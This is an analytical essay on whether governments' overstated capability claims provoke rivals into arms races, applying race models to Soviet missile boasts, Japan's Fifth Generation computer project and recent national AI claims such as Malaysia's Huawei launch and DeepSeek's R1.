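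The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), μ = 1.5 | 25% chance of disaster | 50% | 52% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team in that position cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so it cuts fewer. When each team knows only its own strength, weak teams gamble, but a disaster becomes likely only if every team is weak, since otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins. When all teams' strengths are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is dangerous even between two strong teams. Public information is more dangerous than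 private information in the first row, but safer in the second, where capability matters less and the teams dislike each other less.

Nobody in this model can lie, but it can be used to estimate the effect of a lie that a rival believes. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader's true lead is 0.6, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If the laggard convinces the leader that the lead is only 0.2, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2, and its chance of causing a disaster if it wins doubles from 40% to 80%.

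Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the assumption that the highest score always wins. With two states whose scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, about 65% when m is 6, and more than 99% when m is 50. The higher m is, the more a state gains from skimping on safety, and the more dangerous the race usually becomes.

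As a result, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier at m = 6. Below that, states that discover they are far apart ease off, and this outweighs the extra danger when states discover they are close. By this reasoning, the Soviet missile boasts backfired because nobody could check them, and credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race.

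Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk, since it makes a race look more decisive than it is. Their example was the excitement about language models, which has since proved much better founded than they expected. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that states are more inclined to race if they are certain superintelligence is possible, while moderate uncertainty widens the conditions under which a pause is rational for both sides. A boast that superintelligence is within reach may therefore do more harm than a boast about being third in the world, even though the first boast is less about the speaker's own country.

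The two information models fix each state's resources in advance, so a state can respond only by changing how careful it is. They support the fear that overstated claims make rivals less careful, but they cannot show that such claims lead a rival to buy more chips or ban chip exports.

### Would the rival have acted anyway?

The answer depends partly on whether the two states are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, two games that Jervis compares. In the stag hunt, each side most prefers that both hold back, and it races only because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The payoffs in this table are invented.

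| Contest | A state's choice | Payoff if the other holds back | Payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Race | 3 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so an overstated claim can't change the decision. In the stag hunt, holding back is better only if a government thinks the chance that the other side will also hold back is above two-thirds. An overstated claim that lowers a rival's estimate of that chance from 70% to 60% starts a race that neither side wanted.

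*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks, tend to treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. It disagrees, arguing that they overrate the prize and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If that is right, a state's claims about its AI can affect whether its rivals race. Anyone who thinks racing is the best policy whatever rivals do has no reason to blame boasts for the race.

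Domestic interests in the rival state are another reason to doubt that a boast made the difference, because they can create fear or demand for arms without one. Jervis observes that pressure from a military-industrial complex can make arms attractive for their own sake. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI and politics publication Transformer, traces American fears about China largely to American companies that wanted contracts or lighter regulation. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

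The same account dates the American alarm to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That was a target, not an overstated capability. In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security said that China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern all Americans, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. These fears rested at least partly on real ambitions and progress, so China might have faced the controls even if it had never overstated its capabilities.

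A foreign boast can still help people who already want a build-up. A lobbyist who says a rival is ahead is more persuasive when the rival's own minister agrees. In that case, the boast's effect is the difference it makes to the size or timing of the build-up.

### Race rhetoric and its critics

Some critics think that talk of a race is itself harmful, whoever starts it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separate the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race, and warn about corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accept that the rhetoric also reflects real changes, including China's announced ambitions, and suggest looking for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Transformer's article supports their view but is not independent of it, because its author co-wrote the underlying research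 with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that competition in AI is not a race because it has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its competitors. Their main example is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. This is good evidence that rivals respond to each other, but DeepSeek was responding to a working product, so the example doesn't show that overstated claims have the same effect.

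Arbel and Tokson write that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma. Each government treats the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and responds by investing more, which adds to the evidence that the race is real. The mechanism is plausible, but they do not test it. It also fits poorly with their title, since a race that exists only because people believe in it is still a race while it lasts.

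Others accept that the United States and China are competing over AI but doubt that the race will be decisive. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a piece in January 2026 arguing that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence, much as the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says the competition and the risks are real but thinks Washington's belief in a decisive race to AGI deserves closer examination.

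How much a boast can alarm a rival depends on how much the rival would lose by coming second. If that loss is 5 in the earlier example instead of 10, the rival should prepare only when its estimate passes 24%, so a boast that raises the estimate to 14% should not change its decision. Arbel and Tokson consider one route to a lasting lead, an AI that improves itself and so keeps adding to its advantage. They doubt that the gains would keep growing exponentially, and expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader. A government that does not share this doubt will expect to lose much more by being late, and may have begun to prepare before any rival minister boasted.

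## Soviet missile boasts and Japan's Fifth Generation project

During a race, it is hard to tell whether a government is reacting to a rival's boast or doing what it had already planned. Two episodes are easier to judge because they ended long ago and many of the records are public. Between 1957 and 1961, Soviet leaders boasted about long-range missiles that they hardly had. In 1982, Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and understand speech. Both alarmed the United States, which makes them useful tests of the five premises: that a rival notices a claim, cannot safely ignore it, sees a threat in it, builds up in response, and would not have done so anyway.

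### What Khrushchev said he had

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. In October Soviet engineers put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Both achievements were real, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then began making claims about missile production, which no foreigner could see.

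*Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), a report by the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service, collected every public statement Khrushchev made on the subject. In November 1957 he told a Canadian newspaper that the production of ICBMs had solved the problem of delivering a hydrogen warhead anywhere on the globe. A year later he said the Soviet Union had "successfully set up" production. On 27 January 1959 he told a Communist Party congress that it had organised "serial production", and on 13 February he told workers in the city of Ryazan that it had mastered serial production. The official Soviet translators made the claim sound bigger by changing their English version of the same Russian word from "serial" to "volume".

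Khrushchev gave no numbers. *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) quotes a Soviet commentary that raised the question of how many rockets the country had and answered "Enough!" Lower-ranking officials were sometimes less cautious. In December 1958, at a Geneva conference on preventing surprise attacks, a Soviet delegate named Usachev told an American over dinner that ICBMs were in "mass production" and that more than a token number of bases were already in operation, according to the CIA's *Recent Soviet Statements on ICBM Capability* (1959).

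At that time the Soviet Union had no ICBM on duty. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* dates the first to January 1960 and counts two by the end of that year. The United States had deployed its first in September 1959. Day's *Of myths and missiles* confirms that the Soviet Union had only four when American intelligence got a clear view of its missile force.

Khrushchev's son Sergei once asked him why he exaggerated. Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles was not so important, and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power". He knew the truth and wanted to deter the United States, so his boasts were bluffs as well as overstatements.

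### What American analysts expected

American intelligence agencies pooled their forecasts in secret papers called National Intelligence Estimates. Analysts dated a "first operational capability" from when one launch site would have trained crews and about ten missiles, then estimated how long the Soviet Union would need to reach 100 missiles, and 500. The CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) explains that the analysts knew nothing about Soviet intentions and chose the two totals arbitrarily, to measure how fast the country could build missiles.

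According to the Arms Control Association, in late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, while the Air Force expected 500. The table compares the agencies' joint estimates with the Soviet claims and the number of missiles actually on duty.

| Date | Soviet claim | American estimate | Soviet ICBMs on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 1957 | Production of ICBMs has solved the problem of reaching any target | 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959; 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | None |
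| November–December 1958 | Production "successfully set up" | 10 missiles during 1959; 500 probably in 1962, possibly in 1961 | None |
| January–February 1960 | Enough rockets to wipe any attacker from the earth | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | The first |
| September 1961 | Superior in ICBMs (September 1960) | 10–25 launchers | Four |

The February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. But the table also shows that the estimates fell while Khrushchev's boasts grew stronger, so the analysts were not simply repeating his claims.

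US intelligence agencies lowered their forecasts mainly because they saw so few tests. An estimate from the period in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* counted at least four and possibly six long-range firings since August 1957. By contrast, Soviet crews had been testing a missile with a range of 700 nautical miles about twice a month since 1955. In May 1958 the agencies therefore pushed back their forecast date for the first ten missiles by six months. In November, after reviewing the problem again with outside consultants, they decided that the Soviet Union would probably need three years, not two, to go from ten missiles to 500.

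### How far the boasts moved the estimates

Broadcast monitors in Washington followed Khrushchev's claims, and two CIA analysts studied everything he had said in public about war since the spring of 1957. In *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy*, Gallagher and Southard (1960) called their work a modest contribution to understanding Soviet assumptions. They took "the rapid growth of Soviet ICBM capabilities" for granted, although the Soviet Union had only just put its first ICBM on duty.

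According to the CIA's 1959 memo, Soviet statements changed one judgement. In November 1958 the intelligence agencies had called it "extremely unlikely" that the Soviet Union would have even a limited force of unproven ICBMs by the end of the year. On 23 December, with eight days left in the year, they changed this to "unlikely" after considering what Soviet officials had said in Geneva and elsewhere. They did not change their estimates of when the Soviet Union would have ten missiles or 500.

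Khrushchev's "serial production" speech had no more effect a month later. *Memorandum of Discussion at the 395th Meeting of the National Security Council* (Gleason, 1959) records CIA director Allen Dulles telling President Eisenhower and his advisers that the claim fitted existing estimates, which already assumed that small numbers of missiles would come off the production line that year. Dulles did not think it suggested that the Soviet Union was ahead of those estimates.

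The boasts could still have influenced the estimates indirectly. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) is built around a 1968 talking paper by the agency's Howard Stoertz, who listed several influences on the estimators, including Sputnik, Soviet progress with shorter-range missiles, and worry about whether American bombers would survive an attack. He also included Khrushchev, for fostering a sense of intensified competition in policy statements and private talks with American officials. Such claims may have made it easier to explain away the missing tests. The December 1958 estimate added a note that the Soviet approach to testing was uncertain, which left open the possibility that the Soviet Union would test few missiles and deploy many.

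Stoertz, however, mainly blamed ignorance. American agencies had no evidence about production and could not watch the vast areas where launchers might stand, so they reasoned that finding no launchers did not prove there were none. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but defence planners needed them.

An earlier mistake suggests that analysts could overestimate Soviet missiles with little help from Khrushchev's boasts. At a 1955 air show, Soviet pilots flew past foreign guests in such numbers that American observers overestimated the bomber force. In JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the transcript of a panel discussion, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed. The agencies forecast 500 Soviet bombers by 1961, and CIA economists then showed that the factories could not be building nearly that many. Analysts who were sure that Moscow wanted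 to be able to destroy America's forces in a surprise attack concluded that it must be building missiles instead, and forecast 500 of those. The air show was also a deception, but it concerned bombers, and analysts kept the figure of 500 after the bomber estimate was discredited.

### The Air Force and the election

The Air Force, which would have operated most of the new American bombers and missiles, regularly dissented from the joint estimates because it thought the numbers too low, while the Army often dissented because it thought them too high. When spy planes found no launchers, Air Force generals answered that the planes had not photographed the whole country. Day also describes long disputes about how much floor space a Soviet missile factory needed for each missile.

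People with a stake in an estimate can still make it in good faith. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, disagreed with the Air Force's reading of the data, but in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* he insisted that its officers had offered their estimate honestly. Officers who believe their service's mission is vital will tend to find evidence of a threat more convincing, whether or not they are thinking about its budget.

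Politicians made the agencies' secret estimates public and compared them with American plans, which the agencies had not done. Stoertz notes that critics and defenders of the administration used the same conclusions. The comparison was misleading because it set what the Soviet Union could build if everything went well against what the United States had decided to build. Vice President Richard Nixon told colleagues in January 1960 that the gap came from assuming that the Soviets would make no mistakes and the Americans would make several.

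John F. Kennedy still campaigned on the missile gap. Day shows that Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960, but the secret estimate at the time still projected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In October Kennedy told a television audience that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us in those very decisive weapons" in the early 1960s. He later joked about it in an Oval Office conversation that he secretly recorded, calling himself one of the patriotic and misguided men who had spread the myth.

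These politicians could also quote Khrushchev. A senator who said the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles could point out that its leader agreed, while an official who doubted it had to argue that Khrushchev was bluffing. Tim Naftali, a historian on the Kennedy Library panel, asked how any president could have safely said that in public while Khrushchev was putting pressure on Berlin. On this evidence, the boasts mattered much more in the political argument than in the secret estimates.

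### American missiles and the satellites

By the start of 1960, Eisenhower's advisers had largely stopped believing in a missile gap. At a meeting that January, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said of the new estimate that "it now virtually says there is no missile gap" (National Security Council, 1960). Eisenhower did not think even 140 to 200 Soviet missiles would be decisive. He expected the United States to have about 195 large missiles by the end of 1962, besides those on submarines.

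At the same meeting he approved an increase from 20 to 27 ICBM squadrons and from nine to twelve Polaris submarines. The Defense Department had proposed more missiles and submarines the previous November, and the council approved them without objection before hearing the new estimate. Congress was about to hold hearings on the gap in an election year, so a smaller programme would have been hard to defend, though the minutes do not give that as the reason.

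Kennedy went much further. His first defence plan tripled the rate at which shipyards built Polaris submarines and doubled production capacity for the new Minuteman missile. Yet in February 1961, weeks after he took office, McNamara had told reporters that there was no missile gap. According to WGBH's interview, Republicans asked, perhaps in jest, for a rerun of the election.

Satellite photographs settled how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had deployed. A U-2 spy plane could photograph only a strip of territory on each flight, and the flights over the Soviet Union stopped after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. The first successful Corona satellite returned photographs that August. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers, and Day credits a mission later that year with proving that no missiles were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia. Stoertz's paper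 concludes that the Soviet leaders decided sometime in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better design.

The Kennedy administration did not cut its missile programme when the missile gap disappeared. McNamara called the extra missiles a hedge, because the Soviet Union still had the factories to build a large force later. That argument did not depend on Khrushchev's boasts.

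The last of the five premises is therefore the weakest here. American engineers had been developing ICBMs well before Khrushchev began boasting, and Sputnik would have frightened Americans whatever he said about missile production. His boasts probably enlarged the build-up under Kennedy somewhat by making the missile gap more believable, but nobody can separate that effect from those of Soviet secrecy, the Air Force and the 1960 presidential campaign.

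The bluff did lasting damage to the Soviet Union, and part of the arms race came from the bluff's exposure rather than from anyone believing it. Mihalka argues that the exposure embarrassed Khrushchev and left him visibly weaker than the United States, and that he tried to recover by putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. When that failed too, the Soviet Union began a massive buildup that gave it more than 1,400 ICBM launchers by 1970.

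Some governments have recognized that exaggerated reports of their strength can provoke rivals to arm. According to Mihalka, German officials noticed in the late 1930s that inflated figures for their forces in the British press were pushing Britain to rearm, so they began a new deception to make German rearmament look no faster than Britain's. Soviet officials made a similar correction in 1956 by showing a visiting American general only a few bombers and an old engine factory.

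### Whom the boasts were for

Most of the evidence suggests that the Soviet missile boasts were aimed at foreigners, who heard more specific claims than Soviet citizens did. Khrushchev made several of his strongest statements to American and Canadian journalists, and told Senator Hubert Humphrey in December 1958 that a Soviet ICBM could fly 14,000 kilometres. The Soviet press never printed that figure. Another official told the 1959 party congress that factories were producing "various types" of ICBM, but later versions of the speech omitted the phrase. Sberbank now does roughly the opposite, making modest claims to foreign buyers and bolder ones at home.

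Khrushchev had something to gain at home from boasting about missiles. According to Naftali, Khrushchev decided in late 1959, after visiting the United States, that the Soviet Union was spending too much on its forces. He wanted to cut the conventional army, put money into missiles that would take years to develop, and spend more on consumers. Records show the leadership debating whether apartment buildings should have a fifth or a sixth floor. Saying that rockets would protect the country could help him justify cutting the army, and in January 1960 he told the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, that the country already had enough of them.

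But unlike most AI boasts, the policy depended on being believed abroad. Khrushchev would have lost some popularity at home if Soviet citizens had doubted the rockets, but he feared that Washington would take advantage of Soviet weakness if it doubted them. He also had help that few ministers have today. John Prados, another historian on the panel, said that an American officer working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff was a Soviet spy with access to the intelligence estimates, so Khrushchev could learn what the Americans already believed.

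### What Japan promised and what it built

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project at a conference in Tokyo in 1981 and launched it the next year. Engineers distinguished earlier generations of computers by their components, such as vacuum tubes and transistors, but the fifth was supposed to stand apart by drawing conclusions from stored knowledge instead of only calculating. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts the budget at $500 million over ten years.

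*Supercomputers* (US Intelligence Community Staff, 1983) includes an attached list of the project's ambitious ten-year targets. The planners wanted a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would do 90% of the work correctly, leave the rest to people, and cost at most 30% as much as human translation. They also wanted advisory systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis, which would hold at least 10,000 rules and take questions in ordinary language. The hardware was to perform between 100 million and one billion logical inferences a second. An inference is one step of reasoning, such as deducing from "all whales are mammals" and "this is a whale" that this is a mammal. Each inference took 100 to 1,000 ordinary computer instructions, so the target was equivalent to between ten billion and a trillion instructions a second. The project's planned personal workstation would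 have run two million instructions a second.

These were targets, and no Japanese official claimed in 1982 to have a machine that could translate. But the ministry presented basic research with an uncertain result as something engineers could finish in ten years.

Seven years into the project, its leaders showed their machine to American scientists at Argonne National Laboratory. The Los Angeles Times article *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* described a computer the size of two refrigerators that could not talk. It had 16 processors working in parallel. The team had also built a version with 64, which it said was too heavy to bring, and a trade editor recalled that the original promise had been 1,000. The Japanese leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they had expected.

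Computer scientists at the laboratory were impressed anyway. Ewing Lusk, one of the hosts, thought the machine matched parallel hardware to logic programming (programming with rules of inference) better than American computers did. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the project, said that parallel processing was now the main goal and that progress had been very satisfactory. His team had done respectable research, but it had changed its goal.

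### The programmes that answered it

Within a few years the United States and Europe had large computing programmes of their own. The budgets in the table are Garvey's.

| Programme | Organiser | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan's trade and industry ministry | $500 million over ten years |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | 13 American companies | Private money |
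| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey | Britain | $500 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion over five years |

The three public programmes abroad came to $3 billion, six times the Japanese budget. ESPRIT alone had $300 million a year, also six times Japan's $50 million.

Writers at the time saw Western computing programmes as a reaction to Japan's project. *Project START*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes MCC, ESPRIT and Alvey as a response to "Japan's challenge". A 1988 magazine review of Unger's *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987) mentioned "the panic felt in America and Europe".

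Garvey, a historian of technology, argues that American experts did more than the Japanese government to cause this panic. The central figure is Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, who pioneered expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. American military funders had cut AI research sharply in the 1970s after earlier promises failed, and Feigenbaum wanted the funding restored. He had advised the Japanese planners, whose project drew loosely on his work, and he praised the project as an invited speaker in Tokyo in 1981. After returning home, he toured university departments at his own expense to warn about it.

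In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was becoming more important than raw materials and that Japan, which had few resources, had to dominate the knowledge industry. They called for a large American project, warning that the United States might otherwise become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". American readers had watched Japan's cars and electronics overtake their own and were ready to believe this warning. Colin Garvey counters that the Japanese plan included no commercial products, and adds in a journal article that it was free of military influence and open to foreigners.

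The timing partly supports Garvey. In January 1983, more than a year after the Tokyo announcement, the White House science office held a meeting on supercomputers at which opinions "differed dramatically". The intelligence official who reported on it saw no strong commitment to "any concentrated reaction to the potential Japanese computer project". Strategic Computing followed the book within months. The announcement alone had not made Washington act, although people in the government were already asking what a Japanese success would mean for them.

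Garvey goes too far in calling the project no threat. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, describes it as the ministry's attempt to overtake the American computer industry. The charts attached to the 1983 memo list three national projects, including a $200 million project for high-speed computers. According to the charts, the Japanese government and industry wanted to lead in supercomputing. An American official could reasonably have worried about that whole effort while ignoring everything Feigenbaum said about knowledge and farming.

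### McCarthy's visit

John McCarthy, who had helped found AI research in the 1950s, reviewed the book in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He predicted that the engineers would build parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered a straightforward task. He doubted they would achieve the rest, because some of the goals, such as common sense, depended on scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

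McCarthy had visited the project's institute in Tokyo, which had about 40 young engineers on loan from Japanese companies, and asked who was studying common sense. The answer was "no-one". He complained that Western computer scientists were using "apocalyptic language", as if only one country's computer industry could survive.

He had interests of his own, since he worked on common sense and wanted the government to fund researchers' own proposals instead of a grand plan. But his forecast, which he reached by asking one question on site, was close to what the Los Angeles Times later reported.

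The review also points to possible motives for the American programmes that had little to do with Japan. McCarthy welcomed MCC because the federal government had until recently been almost the only source of money for basic computer research, and he wanted industry to pay for some. Expert systems were starting to produce results that companies would buy. The talks behind MCC had probably started before the book appeared, since thirteen companies rarely agree on a joint venture in a few months, though Feigenbaum's tour had started earlier still. The Pentagon, which ran Strategic Computing, had paid for most American AI research since the late 1950s and was spending heavily again as the Cold War grew tense. Garvey himself thinks ESPRIT's founders were reacting to the size of the American programme, which would make Japan an indirect cause at most.

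Evidence for these other motives is mostly circumstantial, and contemporaries almost always mentioned Japan first. Most likely, several groups wanted public money for computing, and the Fifth Generation gave them a reason that politicians understood. Without it, they would probably have received less money, and later. Garvey quotes a participant in a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "we've got the money".

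### Checking a rival then and now

In both episodes, a real achievement lent credibility to a claim it did not support. Mihalka cites Ladislav Bittman, a former Czechoslovak intelligence officer, who taught that disinformation needs a "rational core" the victim can verify. Sputnik proved that Soviet engineers could launch a large rocket, and people took it as evidence that factories were producing hundreds. Japan's cars proved that its companies could manufacture, but they were weak evidence that a computer could understand speech. An open model with an excellent mathematics score could similarly lend credibility to a government's claims about secret military AI.

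The Soviet Union was far more secretive than Japan. It hid its missiles, and American agencies took almost four years, from December 1957 to September 1961, to correct their worst forecast. Japan invited foreigners to its conferences, let McCarthy ask questions, and published its results in research journals, but its rivals still reacted. Being able to check a claim did not help much when the officials who set the budgets relied on experts who wanted a programme.

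Claims about open-weight AI models can be checked faster than the Soviet or Japanese claims could, as the case of K2 Think showed. A rival's closed models are more like Khrushchev's missiles, and may be even harder to assess, because satellite images can show how many launchers a country has but not what the software in a data centre can do.

A quick correction helps only if it arrives before the money is committed. Eisenhower increased spending 20 months before the estimate of Soviet missiles collapsed, and Kennedy kept his own increase after it collapsed. An AI model goes out of date within months, but chip orders and 20-year power contracts last longer, so a government could spend for years because of a claim that others refuted in a week.

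China's real strength also differs from that of the earlier rivals. Garvey, writing in 2018 about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, thought that this threat, unlike the Japanese one, "may have some substance behind it". Chinese models have since trailed the best American ones by months, whereas the Soviet Union had four missiles when hundreds had been forecast. Even an accurate Chinese announcement would therefore worry Washington, so exaggeration would make less difference.

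## How rivals have reacted to AI claims since 2025

In May 2025 the White House responded within a day to a Malaysian deputy minister's claim about national AI, and the deputy minister withdrew the key part almost as quickly. By comparison, American analysts took almost four years to see through Khrushchev's missile claims. The Malaysian case is the clearest recent example of a great power answering an official AI boast, and its dates are known precisely enough to judge whether the boast changed anything.

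### Malaysia's Huawei announcement, day by day

On 13 May, six days before the Malaysian speech, the US Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule on chip exports (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025), two days before it was due to take effect. According to the news site Domino Theory, the rule would have limited Malaysia and most other developing countries to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, through 2027. The department also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" broke American export controls. It soon softened that wording, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes a revised press release on 16 May.

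On 19 May 2025, Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, launched what she called strategic AI infrastructure in Kuala Lumpur. According to her prepared remarks, reported in a Bloomberg story carried by the Taipei Times, Malaysia would be the first country to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units by 2026. She called the launch "a national declaration". She also told reporters that Malaysia would lead Southeast Asia in using AI, according to *Malaysia Launches Region’s First Sovereign Full-Stack AI Infrastructure* (2025) by Bernama, the state news agency.

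The equipment on show was one server with eight chips. The 3,000 units were a plan by Skyvast of Malaysia and its Chinese partner Leadyo. Bernama counted them as chips, not servers, and the budget supports that count. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* gives $60 million for the 3,000 units, or $20,000 each, a believable price for one high-end chip but far too little for a server holding eight. Even the full plan was small compared with the cluster that the American company Oracle had announced in Malaysia, which could hold 131,000 Nvidia chips, more than 40 times as many.

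On Tuesday 20 May, David Sacks shared reports of the speech on X. He wrote that "the full Chinese stack is here" and that the administration had rescinded the Biden rule "just in time". When Bloomberg asked for comment that day, Teo's office said it was retracting her remarks about Huawei but gave no reason. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

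On Wednesday 21 May the trade ministry went further, saying in *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025) that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim added that Malaysia remained "fiercely independent" between the two powers.

It is hard to see how the government had not endorsed the project, since a deputy minister had launched it and Bernama had listed the Prime Minister's Office and Teo's own ministry among its existing users. Huawei's denial covers sales, but Leadyo could have supplied the demonstration server without any sale by Huawei in Malaysia. Huawei's Malaysian branch had also signed an agreement with Skyvast a month earlier to promote a sovereign AI cloud using Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign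 AI stack*. Nobody has publicly established whose chips were in the server, but there were eight of them, so "national scale" was an overstatement at the launch whoever made them.

The speech could not have caused the American rule change, because six days before it the department had announced the change and told its enforcement staff to ignore the old rule. Sacks's own post also described the decision as already made. The department still had to publish the formal repeal and write a replacement, so the speech might have helped Sacks in later arguments inside the government, but there is no public sign that it did. Sacks was also using the boast to argue for selling more American chips abroad, which is the opposite of what an arms-race explanation would predict.

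Only Malaysia's government visibly changed course. It had been negotiating with Washington over tariffs and chip exports since 6 May, and a delegation was due there within days. The earlier formula for when exaggeration benefits a government included only domestic harms. For a country that buys its chips from one of the rivals, the greater harm can come from abroad within 48 hours.

### Do boasts by middle powers alarm anyone?

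Sacks was worried about Huawei, and Malaysia mattered to him as a market China might win. Nothing in his post suggests he thought Malaysia itself was becoming an AI power.

Other middle powers have made bolder claims since then, and no government appears to have changed a budget or an export rule in response. The Emirati claim that K2 Think beat models 20 times its size drew a rebuttal from a Swiss university laboratory. India's claim to be "in the first group" and South Korea's to be among the top three drew even less response. American officials had already decided to treat the Emirates as a customer. Four months before K2 Think appeared, the two governments announced a partnership under which G42, which helped build the model, would construct a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi for American cloud companies. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called it a milestone towards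 "US AI dominance".

The fact that officials haven't quoted these boasts is limited evidence, because finance ministries rarely name the foreign speech that persuaded them. Boasts from Seoul or Abu Dhabi may add a little to a general fear of falling behind. But if they had badly frightened anyone, some official who wanted money would probably have quoted them.

### What DeepSeek set in motion

The Chinese company DeepSeek caused far more alarm in January 2025, although hardly anyone had boasted on its behalf. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that few people in the West had heard of the company six months earlier. On 20 January it released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and try. A week later its app had overtaken ChatGPT in the iPhone app rankings.

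In his first public reaction, President Trump called DeepSeek's advances "good because you don't have to spend as much money", according to Fortune (2025). The same article quoted an analyst's warning that the national-security side of the government had not yet given its view.

Nobody could check DeepSeek's costs by downloading its model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to at least 20,000 advanced Nvidia chips, about ten times as many. Both figures can be right, since the first counts the chips used in a single training run and the second counts the company's whole stock. Someone who heard only the smaller figure would have thought that catching up was much cheaper than it was.

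Several American measures followed, but officials had begun work on the most important ones before R1 existed.

| US measure | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales to most countries | The Biden administration had planned them by 9 January 2025 and issued them on 15 January | The Trump administration dropped them on 13 May |
| Licences for Nvidia's H20, its best chip still legal to sell to China | Biden officials had considered them | The government imposed them on 9 April; Nvidia said in July that sales would resume |
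| Congressional inquiry into DeepSeek and its dealings with Nvidia | No sign of one | A House committee published a report in April |
| Published government tests of Chinese models | No sign of any | The first results appeared on 30 September |

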